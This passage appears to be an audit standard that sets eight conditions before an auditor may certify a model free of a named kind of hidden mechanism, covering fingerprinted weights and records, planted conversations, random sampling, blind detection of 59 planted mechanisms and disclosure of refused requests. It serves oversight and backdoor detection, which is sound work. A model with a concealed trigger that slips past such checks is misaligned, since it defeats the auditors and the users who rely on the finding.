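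An auditor may report that it found no mechanism of a named kind only if the audit meets eight conditions. First, before the auditor drew any examples, the developer published fingerprints of the weights and of a numbered list of all its records from the previous 90 days, including excluded records and the reason for each exclusion. Second, the auditor planted at least 20 conversations during those 90 days and found all of them on the list. Third, the auditor screened at least 30,000 records drawn at random from the list, and at least 300 from each group it considered high-risk. Fourth, the probe dataset contained at least 10,000 examples, of which the developer withheld no more than ten, and every component that the developer's safety argument relies on would stay in the certified circuit after any ten edits. Fifth, the auditor examined the 200 abstained components with the highest scores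 on any single input and 100 of the others at random, and the report lists every component the auditor could not explain. Sixth, the circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.80 on a sealed reserve set of at least 1,000 examples. Seventh, a separate team planted 59 mechanisms of the named kind in copies of the model, and the auditor found all of them without knowing which copies contained them. Eighth, the report lists every request that the developer refused or left unanswered for ten working days; the developer may redact the details of a request but not the fact that the auditor made it. If the audit fails any condition, the report must name the condition and state that the auditor reached no conclusion about the mechanism. If the audit meets them all, the report must still state that the random sample could have missed triggers rarer than 1 in 10,000 records. The finding expires when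 the developer changes the weights, or if any of 300 checks at random times in the 90 days after release shows a different fingerprint.
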